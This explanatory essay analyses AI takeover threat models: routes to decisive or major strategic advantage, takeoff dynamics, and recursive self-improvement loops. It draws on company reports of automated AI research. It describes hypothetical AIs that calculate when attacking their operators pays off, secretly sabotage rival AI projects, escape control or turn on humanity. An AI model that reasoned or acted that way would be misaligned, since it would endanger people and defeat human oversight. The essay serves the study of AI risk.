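# How AI Capabilities Reinforce One Another on the Way to Strategic Advantage

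## Strategic advantage: decisive, major and multipolar

Some research on the risks of artificial intelligence concerns how much power an AI system, or the people who run one, could gain over everyone else, and by what means. Most of this work is about a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than that. As these writers use the term, an actor has a strategic advantage when its technology, resources or position would let it overpower its opponents or do enormous harm.

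Such an advantage may come from several abilities that reinforce one another. Manipulation can win an AI human collaborators for jobs it cannot do itself, and a cyberattack can turn up information for blackmail. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, set out the idea in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. The argument is "disjunctive" because it describes several things that could happen, any one of which would be enough for disaster. Earlier authors had mostly told a single story, in which a research group builds an AGI and the AGI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics objected that this story depended on many specific assumptions. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a summary of the chapter, Sotala accepts the objection and responds with alternatives to each part of the story.

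### What an AI could do and what it would do

Arguments that AI is dangerous usually combine two claims. The capability claim is that an AI could become able to do major damage to human well-being. The values claim is that an AI might act on values that conflict with humanity's, and so do great harm. Sotala's chapter (published in Polish in 2024 as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*) examines the first claim and leaves a full treatment of the second to others. How manipulation, hacking and other abilities reinforce one another also falls under the capability claim, because it concerns what an AI, or a group with one, could bring about if it tried.

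The separation is useful but leaky, because an AI's values affect how much capability it needs before hostile action makes sense. Sotala borrows a simple model of this from Carl Shulman. Let P be the probability that an attack succeeds, as the AI estimates it, and let EU stand for expected utility, the average value of an outcome by the AI's own lights. A rational AI attacks if

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation).

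Provided that success is worth more than failure, the condition rearranges to a threshold for P:

P > [EU(cooperation) − EU(failure)] / [EU(success) − EU(failure)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and continued cooperation 60. It attacks only if it puts its chances above 60 per cent. If it expects its operators to shut it down however well it behaves, cooperation might be worth only 5, and a 6 per cent chance would be enough, even though its abilities are the same. An AI that cares about people now alive would avoid mass killing and have to rely on subtler methods, which may require more skill.

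Capability is also distinct from power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate, assumes that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls that reading too strong. It argues that Bostrom is interested in intelligence as a means to solve practical problems and shape the future, and that an AI could have a decisive advantage over humanity without being all-powerful. AI systems gaining power is also distinct from humans losing it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that most authors try to show that AI systems might seize a great deal of power, but far fewer try to show that humans would lose theirs as a result. He reserves the word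 "takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the process by which AI becomes far more capable than humanity. In a soft takeoff, the change is gradual and people can keep intervening. In a hard takeoff, the AI passes some critical level, improves very fast and escapes effective human control. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, treats "hard takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms. Sotala instead treats an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own design, as one of three developments that could drive a takeoff, along with a hardware overhang and a speed explosion. He adds that a hard takeoff could begin after the AI has been running for years and progressing slowly.

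Speed matters to strategic advantage because an advantage is relative. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) observes that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive edge over rivals with today's systems but none over rivals only slightly behind. If capability grows exponentially at a steady rate, a six-month lead makes the leader 2⁶ = 64 times as capable as the follower when capability doubles every month, and about 1.4 times as capable when it doubles every year. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's fifth chapter, reports his related point that leading projects in past technologies were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and that if takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

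Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, doubts that the leader will get such a gap. He argues that Bostrom's contemporaries had in mind programs that could go from human level to strong superintelligence in hours or weeks. Extrapolating from large language models, which need long training runs, suggests that this would take months to years at best, so several projects could be taking off at the same time. A slower takeoff makes a single dominant actor less likely, but it does not change the odds that AI as a whole ends up with most of the power. Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, separates the two questions because fast AI development need not be concentrated in a few hands, and slow growth could also lead to a lasting lock-in of values.

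Some routes to a strategic advantage don't require superintelligence. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AIs have only roughly human abilities. He argues that they could still come to outnumber humans and control more resources, and that they would then have the advantage if they coordinated. His argument depends on the AIs' numbers and on their working toward a common goal, and the second assumption is more doubtful.

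### Decisive advantage, and why Sotala added a second threshold

Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. Grace gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". He used the term to ask whether one AI project will gain such an advantage and, if so, whether it will use it to form a singleton, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. The idea is a little older than the term. In a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher discussed a "Decisive Advantage Thesis" drawn from an earlier article by Sotala on the advantages of digital minds.

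Later papers add conditions to Bostrom's short definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a version in which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that anyone could achieve this, since the holder would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to an acceptable level. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes what people who expect such an advantage have in mind. In their view, the first actor to build superintelligence could neutralise every opponent's defences with little sacrifice or risk to itself, and could then maintain an unassailable world order. An actor that could conquer the world only by ruining itself, or only for a decade, might meet Bostrom's definition but would not meet these added conditions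 of low sacrifice and permanence.

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, considered only a decisive advantage, and listed four ways in which AIs could gain one over humans. By 2018 he thought this too narrow, because an AI may be able to cause a catastrophe without being able to rule the world afterwards, and a case for concern does not need to show that it could do both. He therefore defined an AI as having a major strategic advantage when its technology and other assets are "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Following Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, he uses "catastrophic risk" to mean one that might seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill ten million people or more.

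Sotala gives three reasons to consider the lower threshold as well as a decisive advantage. He accepts that planning only for an AI able to dominate the world is conservative and in many ways reasonable, because people who could cope with that AI could most likely cope with a weaker one too. But if a decisive advantage turned out to be very improbable, readers might dismiss most of the work on AI safety as irrelevant, though the danger from lesser advantages would remain. A defence could also be good enough to stop an AI from ruling the world but too weak to stop it from killing ten million people. Finally, a large disaster would strain institutions and make coordination and long-term planning harder, so the next AI project to go wrong could do still more damage.

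The second threshold also changes which abilities deserve attention. Sotala uses the term "crucial capabilities" for abilities that could let an AI cause catastrophic harm even if it is mediocre at everything else. He examines social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good an AI must be at any of these to be dangerous depends on the defences it meets. For instance, the same skill in offensive biology is less of a threat to a world with better biological defences.

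However, Sotala's definition of a major strategic advantage is loose. It specifies an amount of damage but not how probable the damage must be, so two analysts could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether it confers a major advantage. The definition also covers more than AI, since, as Sotala remarks, whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with merely human intelligence. By the letter of the definition, several governments have held a major strategic advantage for decades. This is no reason to drop the term, but it should be read as a measure of danger that doesn't imply unprecedented power.

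### Major is not multipolar

In Sotala's chapter, MSA stands for "major strategic advantage". Readers can easily mistake the M for "multipolar", partly because much writing on AI and world politics concerns competition among several powers. *Narrow AI Nanny*, a post on how an actor might gain control through AI short of superintelligence, also uses "major" and credits Sotala with the term. In that post, however, the term seems to refer more to an advantage gained before superintelligence than to any particular scale of harm.

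"Multipolar strategic advantage" has no settled definition, though "multipolar" alone is common. Chatham House, the London policy institute, uses it for a world in which a wider range of countries, not only the United States and China, build competitive AI ecosystems. That usage describes who has capacity but leaves open whether any of them could do catastrophic harm. As a working definition, a multipolar strategic advantage is a situation in which several actors hold dangerous advantages and none dominates the rest. "Major" then describes how much one holder can do, while "multipolar" describes how many holders there are and how their power compares.

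Sotala's summary table lists the level of advantage (decisive or major) and the number of AIs (single or multiple) as separate entries that can combine freely. One of his example scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", is both major and multipolar. Many actors build unaligned prototypes of modest ability, and many of these turn on humanity despite poor odds of success because each judges that another AI may soon be stronger. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them. If a lone AI caused the same number of deaths and then failed, it would also have had a major advantage, but the scenario would not be multipolar.

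### Ability without willingness

Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. According to Grace, he thought that people who held the advantage were less likely to create a singleton with it than a superintelligence would be. Pimpale includes willingness in the definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has "the unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop all other actors from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to develop its own. In his view, an option that an actor would never take, even in retaliation, hardly counts toward such an advantage.

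This test is stricter than Bostrom's about will but looser about timing, because an actor can meet it before achieving complete domination. The actor only has to permanently stop everyone else from advancing, since an actor that alone keeps advancing will eventually dominate. This does not require a war. Pimpale suggests that an enforceable treaty to set up a joint international AI project, with strong penalties for states that defect, would give a decisive advantage to the collective leadership of the countries in charge.

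Three cases show where the definitions differ. In the first, an AI deliberately destroys human civilisation and perishes with it. Nobody dominates anything afterwards, so the AI had no decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense. It also fails Pimpale's test, because the attack halts its own technology along with its rivals'. The result is still a catastrophe, and Sotala uses this case to argue for the lower threshold. He adds that an AI might hold back while it depends on the human economy for electricity and equipment, because attacking that economy would endanger its own survival. It has less reason to hold back if it can strike selectively or build better infrastructure than it destroys.

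The second case is historical. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and Pimpale extends the window to the mid-1950s, on the ground that only the Americans then had practical weapons together with the means to deliver them. Several hawks, senior officers among them, argued for a preventive war while the window was open. The idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected death toll: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." (Eisenhower took office in 1953, so his words belong to the later years, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.)

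Participants in Grace's reading group disagreed about whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage in 1945. One argued that it could have bombed Soviet cities with its first few nuclear weapons, built more while the Soviet Union was off balance, and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, that its air defences were good, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Someone else doubted that the Americans could have kept such dominance if they had won it. These are forum comments based on general knowledge, and they don't settle the question. Applying Bostrom's definition here requires a judgement about a war that never took place. The absence of an American empire is only weak evidence that the United States lacked the advantage,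 since it may have chosen not to seek one.

Under Pimpale's test, the same absence matters much more. Despite calls for preventive war, the American government did not stop the Soviet programme by force. It tried a peaceful route with the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under a United Nations body, much like Pimpale's treaty, but the Soviet Union rejected it. So the United States probably fails his test for lack of will, regardless of what its bombers could have done. It is easier to argue that the United States had a major advantage, at least in the later years, if Eisenhower's account of the dead was roughly right.

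The third case is Pimpale's own example of a biological weapon that would kill 99 per cent of humanity and spare a select few who are immune. A terrorist group might consider that acceptable, but it is not an option for a democratic state. If both could release the weapon and rule what remained, both would have a decisive advantage by Bostrom's definition, but only the terrorists would by Pimpale's. Even the terrorists might fail the other half of Pimpale's test, which requires the survivors to carry on developing technology. A small group may be unable to do that after the loss of nearly all the world's engineers, factories and farms, in which case its advantage could be major but not decisive.

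Pimpale's criterion is better for estimating how likely a takeover is, because an unused capability harms no one. It is less reliable for identifying dangerous capabilities, since willingness can change faster than technology, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A government's intentions depend on who is in office, and officeholders change. Their aims may also harden once domination is within reach. Foreign governments know this and may consider preventive war against a country that currently has no wish to threaten them. A weapon can also pass from an actor who would never use it to one who might. Bostrom's definition, which depends only on ability, would count the advantage regardless of such changes in willingness.

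### Who holds the advantage

Sotala frames both thresholds in terms of an AI, and when he quotes Bostrom's definition he inserts "an AI" as the holder of the advantage. In Grace's summary, Bostrom asks about a project, which might mean a machine, the team that built it or the team's sponsor. Grace notes that Bostrom also distinguishes the people who work on a project from those who control it, so a large team could be building an advantage for a few people.

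Rendall and colleagues consider states, non-state actors and the AI itself as possible holders of a strategic advantage. They write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy of international relations, in which no authority stands above governments, with a hierarchy. A superintelligence that escapes control might be at the top instead. Much of the disagreement about AI's future is over which of these outcomes to expect. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how far and how fast AI will develop, but disagree about whether its operators will keep control of it. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect machines to take over much human work without enabling any one actor to prevail over all others.

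A company could also hold a strategic advantage, though it can be unclear whether the company or its AI is in control. In another of Sotala's scenarios, Google starts to follow the recommendations of a strategic advisor AI. The advice makes the company richer and bolder, code written by the AI quietly sabotages other firms' AI projects, and Google becomes the dominant world power. Google nominally holds a decisive advantage, but the AI, which Sotala describes as confined but effectively in control, makes the important decisions. It can also be hard to separate a company's power from a state's. Patell and Guest expect that the American government might buy strategic capabilities from private developers or become more closely entangled with them, and they warn that foreign governments could assume such ties even where few exist. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the abilities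 of Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which the holder can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew of them. A nuclear arsenal is public, and threatening to use it may be enough. An AI laboratory's secret drone swarm is covert, and is useful only when the laboratory deploys it. States can hold either kind, while companies and other non-state actors will mostly have to rely on covert capabilities. Pimpale concludes that covert capabilities tend to do greater harm, because their holders cannot benefit from them without using them.

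Very capable AI can also exist without anyone holding a decisive advantage. Grace imagines an AI program whose copies together far exceed the rest of humanity in ability or economic value. If thousands of separate firms, governments and individuals each control some of the copies, the program is not a strategic unit and has no decisive advantage. She adds that most new technologies have turned out this way.

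## How more, faster and smarter AI feed one another

An AI with roughly the ability of a human expert could surpass humanity in three ways. More copies of it could run, each copy could think faster, or the AI could become better at thinking. Sotala calls the corresponding takeoff enablers the hardware overhang, the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion, and matches them with Bostrom's collective, fast and qualitatively superior kinds of superintelligence. Progress on any of the enablers can help bring about the other two.

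### The three enablers

A hardware overhang builds up when hardware improves faster than the software needed to use it. Computers then have more processing power than a human brain, but nobody knows how to turn that power into general intelligence. If someone finds an algorithm that does, there is already enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of AIs. As Karnofsky argues, these AIs might be no smarter than people and still be dangerous because there are so many of them.

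An overhang can also appear later, if the first AIs need so much hardware that only a few can run and better software then cuts the requirement. Sotala gives the example of a system that learned to play Atari 2600 games in 2015 and relied on graphics processors. A year later, another method got better results on an ordinary processor, with less training time.

In a speed explosion, AIs design faster machines and then run on them. An AI that works at human speed develops a second generation of hardware. It thinks faster than humans on that hardware, so it develops the third generation in less time. Suppose, for illustration, that the second generation takes two years to develop and each new generation doubles the AI's speed. The third would take one year, the fourth six months, and the whole series would be over within four years. In practice, physical limits would stop the process, but by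 then AIs might do most tasks far faster than people.

In an intelligence explosion, an AI works out how to build a qualitatively smarter AI, which uses its greater intelligence to build one that is smarter still. There are limits to what greater intelligence can achieve. In weather forecasting, for example, the possibilities multiply so quickly that no amount of intelligence gives an accurate forecast far ahead. Sotala accepts such limits but argues that an AI would not need a master plan for conquering the world, because it could adapt to events faster than its human opponents, just as an expert at a board game beats a novice without having calculated a winning strategy from the first move. He adds that, among humans, more intelligence seems to bring further benefits across the whole range that researchers have documented. This suggests that a smarter AI would be useful, but it is weaker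 evidence that a smarter AI could keep finding smarter designs, as an intelligence explosion requires.

Unlike the other two enablers, the hardware overhang is a stock of unused hardware, which can run out. Once every suitable processor is running an AI, the number of copies can grow only if factories make more chips or better software lets each copy run on less hardware. The two explosions are repeated processes in which each round prepares the next.

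### Six links

More AI can lead to faster AI because copies can work in parallel. Thousands of copies could divide up the work of designing a new chip, checking its circuits and planning its production, so the next generation of hardware would arrive sooner. Spare processors can also speed up a single AI if its calculations can be split among them. More AI can lead to smarter AI because many copies could test different ideas about AI design at the same time, while a small human team would have to try them one after another. Extra copies help less when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

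Faster AI leads to smarter AI because it can do more thinking each month. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a human researcher can do ten months of reasoning about algorithms in one, although any experiment it has to wait for takes as long as before. Speed can also be used to run more copies. If memory allows, a processor that can run one copy at ten times human speed can instead run ten copies at human speed by switching between them. Sotala also mentions that faster AIs would find more efficient algorithms sooner, and so could run more copies on existing hardware.

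Smarter AI leads to more AI when it invents more efficient algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computing power that each copy needs, the same data centre can run twice as many copies. Smarter AI leads to faster AI when it uses the efficiency gain to speed up each copy, or when it designs better chips. However, an estimate that credits the full efficiency gain to both numbers and speed counts it twice. A fourfold gain could allow four times as many copies, copies that run four times as fast, or twice as many copies at twice the speed.

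Any two of the enablers therefore form a loop, and all three together form longer ones. The loops run at very different speeds, because new software can reach every copy of an AI within days, whereas a new generation of chips has to be manufactured. No link is guaranteed to hold, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI may get better at general tasks without getting better at the research activities that limit development, and that more research may fail to produce better systems. The existence of a loop does not establish how fast capabilities will grow, and the loop may die out rather than accelerate.

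### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom offers a simple relation for thinking about how fast an AI would improve:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into making an AI system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. It may come from the system's developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or the inverse of how much it responds to a given amount of effort. If optimisation power and recalcitrance both double, the system improves at the same rate as before.

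More AI and faster AI raise optimisation power by supplying more hours of research per month, and smarter AI raises it by improving the quality of those hours. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance for a while, since an AI can gain a great deal by spreading onto existing machines. Recalcitrance rises again when the easy improvements run out. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the system becomes the main source of its own improvement. After it, a gain in intelligence raises the optimisation power behind the next one.

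The relation is close to a definition, and neither quantity has an agreed unit. Predicting anything from it requires knowing how recalcitrance changes as the AI improves.

### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

A simple model fills this gap with a single number. Suppose AIs do all the research on AI software, so the research done per month is proportional to how capable the software is. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research (all the research ever done on the problem) doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes the software four times as capable. If r is 0.5, cumulative research has to grow fourfold to make the software twice as capable.

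One doubling of capability therefore requires the stock of research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But the AIs that do the research are now twice as capable, so the work gets done twice as fast. Dividing one factor by the other gives

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r).

| r | New research for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
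|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |

At r = 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, but the AIs also work twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Below 1, the research needed grows faster than the AIs' speed, so each doubling takes longer than the last, although progress never stops. Above 1, the AIs' speed grows faster, so each doubling is shorter. In Bostrom's terms, every doubling of capability multiplies recalcitrance by 2^((1 − r)/r), so recalcitrance rises if r is below 1, stays constant at 1 and falls above 1.

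Taken literally, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time for any r above 1. At r = 1.2 with a first doubling of six months, they would all fit into about 4.6 years. No physical system can do that, so r would have to fall at some point, and the number of doublings before then is what matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this infinite case, a much narrower definition than Sotala's. The paper mainly uses a weaker notion, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute (the computing power used to train a model). Even full automation of AI research does not guarantee this acceleration, because progress could still slow as new ideas become harder to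 find.

Fast progress is also different from accelerating progress. In the minimal model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), higher baseline research productivity speeds everything up without changing whether the process amplifies itself. Here too, twice as much research at every level of capability would halve all the doubling times but leave their ratio the same. A field can therefore advance very quickly with r below 1. It can also pass r = 1 unnoticed, since at r = 1.2 the second doubling takes only 11 per cent less time than the first, which would be easy to miss in noisy data.

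### Limits on computing power, experiments and chips

AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments, which the model has so far left out. A smarter researcher with the same number of processors may soon be waiting for results. Let a be the percentage by which research speeds up when software capability rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays fixed. The ratio between successive doubling times is then 2^(1/r − a), and progress accelerates only if r × a is greater than 1. If a is 0.5, r has to be above 2. At an r of 1.2, where progress accelerated before, each doubling would now take 26 per cent longer than the last. If experiments were a complete bottleneck, a would be 0 and, at the same r, each doubling would take 78 per cent longer than the last.

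The value of a is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. This shows that experiments take a lot of computing power, but not how well better ideas could make up for a shortage of it. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure that from changes in relative prices, but their findings were inconclusive.

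Training compute can also limit the loop. According to Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs. In the extreme case, each algorithmic improvement helps only if there is enough training compute to exploit it, so capability levels off if compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. But developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If they had expected less compute, they might have looked for different ones.

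Some gains also have low limits. Software that uses a processor at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Similarly, if two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, training would still cost half as much even if that process became free. In such cases Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls until AI begins to help with the other process.

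The hardware loop is slower because someone has to make the chips. Sotala notes that a speed explosion can go only as fast as the part of manufacturing that still needs humans, so a rapid one requires most of the process to be automated. If a chip takes twelve months to design and twelve to manufacture, AI that makes the design work ten times as fast cuts the cycle from 24 months to a little over 13. Further gains in design then make almost no difference until the factories also speed up. Good security might stop an AI from taking over chip factories by hacking, but it would not help if the owners had put the AI in charge, or if the AI could buy what it needed on the open market.

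In another loop, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration by itself, though they expect economic loops to be slower than the software loop. They estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Such growth can keep progress steady even when r × a is below 1, so a long period of steady progress doesn't prove that the software loop is strong. The supply of chips and power also depends on politics. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

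### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, and his co-authors roughly estimate how close the software loop is to this threshold. Their condition has the same form as r × a > 1, but in place of r they use the "return to R&D", which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In their figures, efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return is about 1.

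They then split a into two parts. The first is how much a better algorithm adds to a model's capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale for comparing AI models. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points. The second is how much each extra point adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculate how large it would have to be to meet the condition, which is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if moving from one to the other made its research 15 per cent more productive.

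The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9 per cent per point. On these numbers, r × a is a little under 0.6. If nothing else grew, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take about a third longer than the last.

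Most of the inputs to this result are weak. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent per point. Engineering is also only one part of research, so faster engineers do not speed up the whole process equally. An error in the other direction could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to R&D would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to around 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they estimate. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

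The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, so it may hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each further point has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The estimate is best read as mild evidence that the software loop could not yet sustain itself in mid-2026, and it gives little indication of how long that will remain true.

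### What AI companies report about their own research

Much of the newest evidence comes from AI companies describing their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, choose which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

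OpenAI reports that its research organisation now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and eight hours of its running time count as one agent-workday, whatever it achieves in them. The human workdays are those of everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time was still less than the humans' working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

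Spending on agents has risen even more steeply. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at OpenAI's public prices. From the company's chart, Willison (2026) estimates that the figure was near zero in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June, with most of the rise after late July. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, part of the jump may reflect a higher price per unit of work rather than more work.

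OpenAI's data on results are more informative than its data on usage. Success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, though an AI system judged which tasks had succeeded and OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents did. Each active experimenter was also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power had grown a great deal over the same period, so the agents can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

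In August, OpenAI restricted the use of Astra after finding preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59 per cent, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. One would expect this if computing power were so scarce that researchers had more experiments than they could run. It also suggests that restricting one model may redirect the loop rather than slow it down.

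The evidence in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points the same way and has similar problems. The paper reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20 per cent of the published research in a benchmark called CORE-Bench in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. But it acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, which requires evidence from inside the companies. Some of that evidence concerns judgement as well as coding. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025.

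Anthropic engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But code is only one input to research, and more of it creates other work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code has become the constraint. Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, by which the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code took half of a research project's time and AI made it eight times as fast, the whole project would take 56 per cent as long as before, a speed-up of less than two.

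Outside reviewers have criticised both the data and the inferences. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses Anthropic's February risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's. It also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The model above supports this objection, because r × a can exceed 1 while people still do part of the work. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and notes that nearly all of it comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. An intelligence explosion may therefore be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

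### Better at research, or better at everything?

Even a strong software loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into AI research for the loop to accelerate. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in fields such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check answers quickly and easily. Progress could spread to other fields, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for AIs to learn from far fewer examples.

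The capabilities crucial to strategic advantage differ in how easily an AI can practise them. Much of hacking is software work, and a computer can often check whether an attack on a test system has succeeded. An attempt to win someone's trust, however, may take weeks to show a result, and a biological design has to be tested in a laboratory. If progress sped up only on tasks that computers can check, AI would probably get better at cyberattacks first, and might end up far ahead of people in one crucial capability but mediocre in the others.

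## What manipulation, cyberattack and biological design can each do alone

Sotala introduced the concept of crucial capabilities to cover an AI that is far better than people at one thing and mediocre at the rest. Sotala observes that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it would have the abilities needed to take over the world. An AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, though it might not count as superintelligent. Sotala thinks crucial capabilities could emerge at any point between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence.

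Sotala also uses the notion to argue that an AI only has to excel in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for doing harm. This is his answer to the common objection that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody need fear an AI that is "superintelligent" in general. He does not regard his three examples (manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare) as a complete list. Manipulation and hacking are also among the six "superpowers" that Bostrom lists in *Superintelligence*.

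### Why the danger threshold depends on the defence

Sotala lets the analyst choose what scale of harm counts as dangerous. The skill an AI needs to cause that much harm depends on the defences it meets, so the threshold can fall even if AI doesn't improve, for instance if hospitals connect more of their equipment to the internet or a country cuts back its disease surveillance. The threshold can also rise, perhaps with AI's help, since a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. Establishing that a capability is crucial therefore requires evidence of how the skill fares against realistic defences, not just a high score on a test of skill.

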